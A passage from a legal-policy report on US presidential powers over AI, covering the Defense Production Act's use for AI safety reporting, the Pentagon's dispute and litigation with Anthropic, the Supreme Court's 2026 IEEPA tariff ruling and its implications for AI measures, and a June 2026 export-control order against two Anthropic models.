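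A better explanation may be that these administrations inherited finished rules. Biden could choose when to use Commerce's procedure and against whom, so he gave up little by keeping it. For the grid, he inherited an overdue rule and a narrow ban, and the industry did not know what it could buy. Ending that programme removed the uncertainty at once. The grid programme imposed its first restriction faster than any of the others, in less than nine months, and was the only one to lapse.

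Congress's action cannot explain why Trump kept the investment programme in January 2025, because the statute came eleven months later. It does make the programme's future more secure. It also shows that emergency powers can create a new system as well as preserve one that Congress designed, which was their role in export controls. The executive branch built the investment programme first, and Congress adopted much of it after seeing it work. That sequence could be useful for AI policy, but the programme took nearly 17 months to bind anyone and never restricted what American developers could build at home.

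The new grid emergency will test whether finished rules help a programme last through a change of president. If the Energy Department meets its December deadline, its rules will have been in place for about two years when the next president takes office in January 2029. The 2020 programme's only ban had been in force for four days when Biden suspended it.

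## The Defense Production Act and AI developers, 2023–2026

Unlike IEEPA, the Defense Production Act does not require a foreign interest, so a president can use it on American companies that train models in the United States. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make AI developers report their safety tests. In February 2026 President Donald Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, drop two safety restrictions. No court has ruled on whether the Act allows either use.

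### Contracts, information and an expiry date

Congress passed the Act with seven titles during the Korean War but let four expire in 1953, including those that let the government requisition property and set wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Two of the remaining powers matter most for AI.

Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts, known as "rated" orders, and fill them before other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Wilfully refusing a rated order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company that breaks another contract to fill a rated order does not have to pay damages. The president can also allocate materials and services, but he may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is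 scarce and essential to national defence.

Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information by regulation, subpoena or other means. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, and Congress has specified that the power covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department has used the power for decades to run compulsory surveys of particular industries.

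Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times. Recent extensions have been short. Those parts lapsed on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026. The annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* notes that agencies could not issue new rated contracts during the 2025 lapse, though they could arguably still place orders under existing ones. Four sections never expire, including the one on reviewing foreign investment, which President Donald Trump used against ByteDance in 2020. The power to issue rated contracts is not among them.

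A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed adding the same extension, to 30 September 2031, to another bill. The last confirmed expiry date set by Congress is 30 September 2026, but the administration continued to use the Act after that date. *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries on 8 October. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported that Trump invoked the Act again later that month to raise oil production. Congress has therefore probably passed another extension, but these announcements do not establish how long it lasts.

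### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

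The main threshold was high for its time. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. The duty was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, and companies had to report while they were still planning them. They had to disclose:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from attack
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they guarded them against theft
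- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously, and any steps taken to reduce the risks found

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the third item covered tests of whether a model could copy itself or help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or influence events. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

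The order did not set a safety standard or require approval before release, so a developer could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day.

Developers were to begin reporting in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). At first, the Commerce Department surveyed companies individually. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The comment period closed in October, but the department never issued a final rule. No developer sued, perhaps because the largest had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks.

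### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

The same order contained a separate instruction based on IEEPA. Trump had told Commerce on 19 January 2021 to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Trump's instruction relied on the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the Treasury later used against Tornado Cash. Biden added a requirement that the providers report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could assist in cyberattacks.

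Commerce proposed a rule covering both duties on 29 January 2024. Providers would have had to run a written identification programme, apply it to their foreign resellers, and find out who ultimately owned each foreign account. Commerce could also have restricted accounts from particular countries or customers. This proposal did not become final either.

Biden needed two statutes because IEEPA could cover foreign customers' cloud accounts but probably not an American developer's own test results. The cloud proposal also addressed a gap in export controls, which at the time restricted selling advanced chips to China but generally not renting out the same chips over the internet.

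### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, which ended the reporting duty. If Commerce had finished its rule, the duty would have remained until the department repealed it, normally after public notice and comment. Trump could have declined to enforce a finished rule, but repealing it would have required an explanation that a court could review.

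Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers did not depend on Biden's, so Commerce could still use it to write a rule on identifying them. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also remained in use, because California put it into a 2025 law on frontier developers.

### Supplies or safety

Critics of the reporting duty argue that Congress wrote the Act to help the government obtain goods it needs, and that whether a model would help a customer make a biological weapon has little to do with whether the military can buy the model. The power to collect information under section 705 is also tied to administering the rest of the Act. If no other part lets the president regulate the safety of commercial software, critics say, he cannot collect information for that purpose. They can also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for presidential or agency decisions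 of great economic or political weight. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) makes the broader complaint that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries.

Defenders reply that Congress did much of the expanding. In testimony to a House committee, Levin (2025) listed the broader definition of "national defense" among Congress's main changes to the Act. The term now covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. A model that can find flaws in a power station's software plausibly falls within that definition. Defenders also rely on the clause about industry studies. Commerce argued in 2024 that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on frontier models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether foreign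 spies could steal them.

The defenders probably have the better argument where a report concerns security, computing capacity or reliability, since a military buyer would want all three. Their case is weaker for tests that concern only misuse by the public. A duty to report is also much less intrusive than a licence, so the major questions doctrine is harder to apply.

But the definition of national defence describes the purposes for which a president may use the Act's powers and does not give him new ones. The Act contains no general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. The closest is the power to control civilian distribution, which requires scarcity, and a model that anyone can easily copy is hard to call scarce. H.R. 7688, as published, would also narrow that power by limiting each use to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

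### The threat to compel Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

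Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not accept, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. Or the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted the contradiction in treating the company as both a threat to national security and essential to it.

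Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Act, and it is doubtful that he could have won in court. Title I clearly lets the government require a company to fill its orders first for a product the company already sells. It is less clear that the government can also change the terms of sale. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms, or if the supplier does not supply the item ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

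The government would have had some answers. Lin found that the restrictions on defence work were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon could therefore have said that it wanted the same model under a different contract, a smaller demand than retraining it. The Act also refers to allocating services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have raised harder questions, including whether the government was compelling speech.

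### Two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, although the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

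Agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to them. Neither office does military work. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause funded projects that used Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended the model a few days later.

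Formal letters dated 3 March followed. They made Anthropic the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, neither of which requires a declared emergency. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each statute in a different court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

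| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress's 2010 response to risks in military technology purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Designation paused, 26 March 2026 | Pause refused, 8 April 2026 |
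| Main ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. Lin pointed out that it gives no power to bar a company from civilian agencies, or to make military contractors stop all other business with that company. In court, the government accepted much of this and said contractors could use Claude in two ways that Hegseth's post had not permitted. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department stated that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation did not stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for the military.

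### Opposite rulings

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures after 27 days and gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims five months later. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising its policy on military AI, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

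Lin's ruling drew heavily on the government's own evidence. The government's whole case was in a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote three days after the public announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed without contradiction that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what the Pentagon types. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

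The appeals court in Washington, however, declined in April to pause the other designation, weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that an unpredictable model could itself be a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

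On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The different statutes explain part of this disagreement. One refers to an "adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company in a dispute with its customer, while the other refers to a "person", which clearly includes such a company. The judges also considered different risks. Lin examined whether Anthropic could or would sabotage a deployed model and found almost no evidence of it, while Katsas was concerned that restrictions built into the model could cause problems without anyone interfering. The wording of the statutes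 does not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, since both were applying the First Amendment to the same events.

The majority's reasoning could apply to many other suppliers, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, raised a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another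 supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude in its payroll department.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice the statute requires. The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

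The designation under the 2018 act remains in force for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the purchases the act covers. Lin's judgment blocks the wider ban on civilian agencies and on contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in sales. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that contractors had to follow both cases at once because some of their duties under the 2018 act continued after Lin's March injunction.

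The government's own actions also weakened the ban. By April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. In June the government took two of the company's models offline under another ordinary statute.

### Powers to secure AI companies

Some writers want presidents to use their powers to protect AI developers from theft and sabotage. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the security of frontier laboratories is a national security responsibility and should not be left to private business decisions. No single statute covers everything such a policy might include.

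| Possible measure | Most likely authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on how laboratories protect their models | Defense Production Act, section 705 | The unresolved dispute over what information the Act covers |
| Priority delivery of chips or security equipment | Defense Production Act, Title I | The order must promote national defence |
| Money for secure data centres or equipment | Defense Production Act, Title III | Congress must provide the funds |
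| Joint security plans among competing laboratories | Defense Production Act, section 708, which shields approved agreements from antitrust claims | Companies join voluntarily |
| Blocking risky foreign investors | Defense Production Act, section 721 | Applies only to foreign investors |
| Keeping an adversary's equipment out of data centres | IEEPA, through the 2019 communications technology order | Requires a foreign interest |
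| Security standards for suppliers to the government | Procurement law and contract terms | A company can decline to sell |

A president could do a lot with these powers, especially for companies that want help. Sections 708 and 721 are also exempt from the Act's expiry date. But none of the measures would impose binding security standards on a laboratory that is American-owned, uses trusted equipment and does not sell to the government, so doing that would almost certainly take a new law.

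Officials are still looking for wider uses of their existing powers. In November 2026, Hegseth and other officials considered using an emergency law to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The law does not let a president choose a private company's executives, but an official said it could be used to make Nvidia shift production, which is close to what Title I was written to do.

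## The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Although the case did not concern AI, the justices had to interpret the same list of powers that a president would need for almost any emergency measure on AI. They also disagreed about how clearly Congress must speak before a president can put an old statute to a new use.

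### A year of tariffs

Soon after returning to office in 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and over "large and persistent" trade deficits. In response to the drug emergencies, he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a 10 per cent tariff on most Chinese goods. In response to the trade deficits, he imposed "reciprocal" tariffs, which Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* dates to April 2025. These were at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner, and higher for dozens of them.

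Trump changed the rates often. Within about a week of announcing the reciprocal tariffs, he raised China's from 34 to 84 per cent, and a day later to 125 per cent. Together with the drug tariffs, this brought the rate on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. In August 2025 he imposed a tariff on India for buying Russian oil. He reduced India's tariffs six months later, after India promised to stop, according to the US government.

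Two small businesses sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and won a preliminary injunction. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, which also ruled against the tariffs. The full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, agreed because the tariffs were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Four of its judges would have ruled out any tariff under IEEPA, while four others would have upheld the challenged tariffs.

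The Supreme Court heard both cases together on 5 November 2025. It affirmed the Federal Circuit's judgment and ordered the Washington case dismissed, because only the trade court had jurisdiction. The government kept collecting the tariffs during the appeals, so they stayed in effect for about a year even though all three lower courts had ruled against them.

### Why "regulate" does not include "tax"

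The government relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, began by noting that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose one in peacetime. The tariffs were therefore lawful only if Congress had delegated that power in IEEPA.

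Roberts gave several reasons for concluding that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The act lists nine things a president may do, such as "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties, the words Congress uses in its tariff laws. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It accepted that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate share trading but may not tax it. IEEPA also lets the president "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading the word to include taxation would have made part of the act unconstitutional. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs.

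Justice Elena Kagan counted 99 powers in the statute by combining its nine verbs with the 11 kinds of dealing they govern. The 98 powers other than regulating importation restrict or control foreign transactions without raising money.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought it made little sense that a president could use IEEPA to stop all imports from China but not to charge a $1 tariff on them. He also stressed that Congress had copied the phrase from the Trading with the Enemy Act two years after an appeals court used it to uphold President Nixon's surcharge. Roberts replied that one lower-court decision had not settled what the phrase meant, and that taxing imports is a different kind of power from banning them, even when the tax is milder.

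Kavanaugh's objection is reasonable as a policy argument, but the distinction probably helps a president who wants to restrict AI. Most proposals to do so under emergency powers involve bans, freezes or licences, which the majority treated as ordinary uses of the act.

### The split over major questions

The Court had already used the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress, to reject a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers and a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt. In the tariff case, the six justices in the majority split three to three over whether to use it.

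Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied the doctrine. He pointed to the lack of any precedent and to the government's own claims that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion. He refused the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes, reasoning that emergencies are a convenient excuse for taking power from Congress. He also refused an exception for foreign affairs, but only for tariffs, over which the president has no constitutional power of his own.

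Gorsuch and Barrett agreed with Roberts's opinion but disagreed with each other about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power by requiring a president to point to clear words in a statute. He is particularly worried that once a court has found a power in a vague statute, Congress can rarely take it back, because the president would veto the attempt. He accepts that the rule may have less force where the president has his own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. Barrett sees the doctrine as part of reading a statute sensibly. In her view, a reader who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress will expect Congress to make the largest decisions itself, but evidence less explicit than the clear words Gorsuch requires can show that it chose to delegate one.

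Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the tariffs failed on an ordinary reading of the statute. Jackson also relied on the committee reports from 1977, which described a power to control or freeze foreign property.

Kavanaugh accepted the doctrine but thought IEEPA was clear enough to satisfy it. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where the Court had never used it. Thomas went further in a separate dissent, arguing that Congress may give the president its power over foreign trade almost without limit.

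Lower courts must follow the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined. Those parts establish that the taxing power belongs to Congress and that IEEPA does not delegate it, for the textual reasons above. The section on the major questions doctrine had only three votes, so it does not bind lower courts, but earlier majority decisions on the doctrine still do. Roberts also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

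Kavanaugh counted six justices (the three dissenters and Kagan's group) who would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. That count helps a president less than it seems to, because Kagan's group had just voted against one without needing the doctrine. Law professor Ronald Levin, in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review), thinks the doctrine came out of the case weaker. He sees no sign that Roberts would have decided anything differently without it, and he calls Barrett's support "nominal at best".

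### The emergencies themselves

The Court did not review either emergency declaration, and its ruling removed the tariffs without ending the emergencies. The challengers had argued that the tariffs did not meet IEEPA's requirement to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Kavanaugh noted that the majority did not address or rely on this argument, which he thought insubstantial.

In the section that only three justices joined, Roberts mentioned the government's claim that no court may review a declaration. He treated it as a reason for caution about the powers that a declaration gives the president. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, suggests that judges who doubt an emergency may often respond this way, reading the statute narrowly instead of calling the president's claim a fiction. Judges would probably still accept a president's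 declaration of an emergency over AI, but they might examine the measures more closely if the emergency looked contrived.

### Repaying the money

The justices left refunds to the trade court. ANI's *US Refunds $100B in Invalidated Trump Tariffs, CBP Reveals* (2026) puts the amount collected at $166 billion. Levin puts it at more than $200 billion, though the two may be counting different things.

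The customs agency opened an online system for refund claims on 20 April, two months after the ruling, according to the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEPPA) Tariff Refunds Fact Sheet* (2026) from Rep. Castro's office. EY (2026) reported that the agency expected the first phase to cover about 63 per cent of the affected import entries. The agency recalculates each bill without the tariff and adds interest to the refund, according to Steptoe's *CBP CAPE Mechanism Begins Processing IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. The first payments went out around 11 May. By 31 July the agency had paid about $100 billion, including interest, and had accepted claims worth $128.68 billion, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026).

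Refunds on older imports were disputed because Customs normally cannot reopen a bill once it is final. On 27 March a trade court judge ordered refunds on those imports too (Mondaq, *Trade Alert IEEPA Refund Process Update*). In June a judge urged the government to pay faster (Seth, *US trade court to Trump administration*, 2026). In August government lawyers argued that the judge had no authority to order refunds for companies that had never sued (ABC News, *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers*, 2026). Customs also postponed the next phase of its refund system while it checked that refunds would not affect other duties (Law360, *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'*).

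Refunds go to the importers who paid the tariffs, though Kavanaugh noted that some may already have passed the cost to their customers. Tariffs are still among the easier unlawful measures to undo, because customs has a record of every payment. If a court struck down a ban on an AI service after a year, it could let the company reopen but could not return the customers who had moved to a competitor.

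### Other routes to a tariff

Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling would not greatly restrict presidents, because other statutes might support most of the same tariffs. He said the majority had in essence decided that Trump "checked the wrong statutory box". The other statutes require more preparation than IEEPA did as Trump interpreted it, or allow less.

| Statute | What must come first | Main limit |
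|---|---|---|
| Trade Act of 1974, section 122 | A large and serious balance-of-payments deficit | 15 per cent, for 150 days |
| Trade Act of 1974, section 201 | A trade commission finding that imports seriously injure an industry | 50 per cent, falling after a year |
| Trade Act of 1974, section 301 | An investigation and talks with the foreign country | Must respond to that country's unfair practice |
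| Trade Expansion Act of 1962, section 232 | A Commerce Department finding that imports threaten national security | Covers only the goods investigated |
| Tariff Act of 1930, section 338 | A presidential finding that a country disadvantages US commerce | 50 per cent |

By 11 March, less than three weeks after the ruling, Dreeben was already describing how Trump had turned to other legal tools. The Regulatory Review reports that Trump has since reimposed some tariffs under other statutes and that opponents are challenging those in court as well.

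The defeat therefore reduced Trump's flexibility more than it reduced his tariffs. He could no longer use IEEPA to triple a country's tariff rate in a few days, or to impose a tariff over oil purchases without first finding a trade statute that allowed it. If a president lost a similar case about AI, the effect would depend on which other statutes he could use. He could turn to export controls if the case concerned foreign access to AI, but no existing statute clearly lets him license American developers.

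### Three hypothetical AI measures

No court has applied the ruling to an AI measure, so its implications for the three measures below are inferences from IEEPA's wording and the justices' reasoning.

#### Blocking a foreign developer's property

A president who wanted to freeze a foreign AI company's American assets and stop Americans from dealing with it would rely on the words "block", "prohibit" and "dealing in". The foreign-interest requirement would be easy to meet, because the company would own the bank accounts, contracts and servers being frozen.

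The major questions doctrine would not help the company much either. Presidents have frozen foreign property under IEEPA since 1979, and the majority cited earlier sanctions to show what the nine verbs mean. The ruling probably makes such freezes legally safer. The company would have a better chance arguing that a freely available model is not property, as in the Tornado Cash case, or that the order restricts informational materials, as in the TikTok case. Those arguments succeeded.

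#### Barring foreigners from an American model

Here a president would rely on the power to "prohibit" the "exportation" of property or "transactions involving" it. Because the American developer owns the model, the foreign interest would have to be the customer's, most obviously under a subscription or a contract for access. The government's argument would be weaker for a free service that needs no account. Past embargoes would support its argument, since presidents have long used IEEPA to stop Americans from selling their own goods to countries such as Iran.

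The doctrine could matter more here. Embargoes usually cover a hostile country or a list of named people. Cutting off every foreign customer, including those in allied countries, from a leading American product would be new and could be very expensive. But the tariffs failed largely because IEEPA does not mention taxes. It does mention prohibiting exports, and most of the justices would probably find that clear enough. The exemption for informational materials would be a greater danger to the order. An order that instead let foreigners keep their access but charged them a levy would almost certainly fail, because IEEPA gives no power to tax and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

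The president could also use export controls, which need no emergency. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, argues that the ruling could apply to those too. Under Gorsuch's approach, the question is whether the president would have any power left if the statute did not apply. Del Terzo thinks he would have none over civilian technology, because a president cannot on his own authority stop a private company from selling abroad. The president has a better argument for technology with clear military uses, because he commands the armed forces. A frontier model that can both write advertisements and find flaws in military software would fall in between.

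#### Licensing domestic training runs

To require American developers to obtain a licence before training a model above a certain size, a president would have to combine IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "use" of property with its permission to act through "licenses". Both phrases are broad, but IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in the property, and there is no obvious one when an American company trains a model on its own computers. Government lawyers might point to foreign shareholders, but a shareholder ordinarily owns part of the company, not its computers.

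The major questions doctrine would also be at its strongest here, because the order would use a statute about foreign property to create a licensing system for a major domestic industry, and no president has used IEEPA that way. Even the dissenters might not side with the president. Kavanaugh stressed that tariffs do not apply to goods produced in America, and he supports the doctrine in domestic cases. Kagan and the justices who joined her might read IEEPA more generously, but they would still have to find a foreign interest.

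A president could try to reach the same result by banning imports of the advanced chips used for training, most of which are made abroad, and licensing only buyers who accepted limits on how they trained models. The foreign interest would then be much easier to show. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* describes a similar tactic, in which a future president uses IEEPA to ban imports of petrol cars as a climate policy, and suggests that a ruling for Trump would have cleared the way for it. But the Court rejected tariffs, not import bans, so that route is still partly open. A challenger would argue that the chip order was really a domestic licensing system and needed clear authority from Congress. That argument would probably win if the conditions had little to do with the foreign threat the president had declared.

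### The case for reading foreign affairs powers broadly

Kavanaugh's dissent is the main argument that these limits are too strict. He argues that Congress deliberately writes such statutes in general terms because it cannot foresee every foreign threat, so demanding precise wording defeats its purpose. The Court has long accepted general wording. In 2004, for example, it ruled that a law authorising force let the government detain an American who had joined the Taliban, although the law did not mention detention. Thomas traced the practice to 1790, when the First Congress let the president write the rules for licensed trade with Native Americans. In 1794 Congress let him place an embargo on all ships in American ports if he thought public safety required it.

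This argument is strong for sanctions on a foreign developer and fairly strong for a ban on foreign access. Roberts left it open by confining his answer to tariffs. The argument is much weaker for domestic training licences, because a foreign threat does not by itself make an American company's research a matter of foreign affairs.

Del Terzo considers the Biden administration's controls on investment in Chinese technology more vulnerable to legal challenge than export controls or the review of foreign investment in the United States. The government had never before used IEEPA to restrict American investment abroad in that way, and he recommends a more specific statute. Congress had passed one, the COINS Act, two months before the ruling, so anyone who challenged the existing rules now would be opposing a policy that Congress has since adopted.

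Few companies may want to bring such cases. Del Terzo points out that importers could easily prove their losses from tariffs, while companies subject to export or investment controls often prefer not to antagonise their regulator. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon show that an AI developer will sometimes take that risk, but Anthropic sued after the government had already cut it off.

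## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the review system around it

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners everywhere from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless the company obtained a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department relied on export controls, which do not require a declared emergency. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had decided whether using a model over the internet is an export.

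| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners only |
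| 30 June | Commerce withdraws its controls, and access returns the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI may release GPT-5.6 widely |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes its voluntary framework but does not publish it |

### The voluntary review order

Anthropic had announced an earlier version of Mythos in April. It was unusually good at finding flaws in software, a skill useful for both repairing and attacking systems. The model was one of the reasons for the June executive order. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected a draft that gave the government 90 days to test a model because he thought it would stifle innovation. The version he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

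The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for those models' developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose the partners. Just Security noted that the 30 days come before the release to partners, not to the public, and that the order doesn't limit the length of the partners-only stage.

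Developers could also decline to take part, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out. Section 3 of the order states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. That statement covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Commerce could therefore use its export powers ten days later without breaching the order, although companies had good reason to think the administration had just ruled out such a step.

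### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software against attack.

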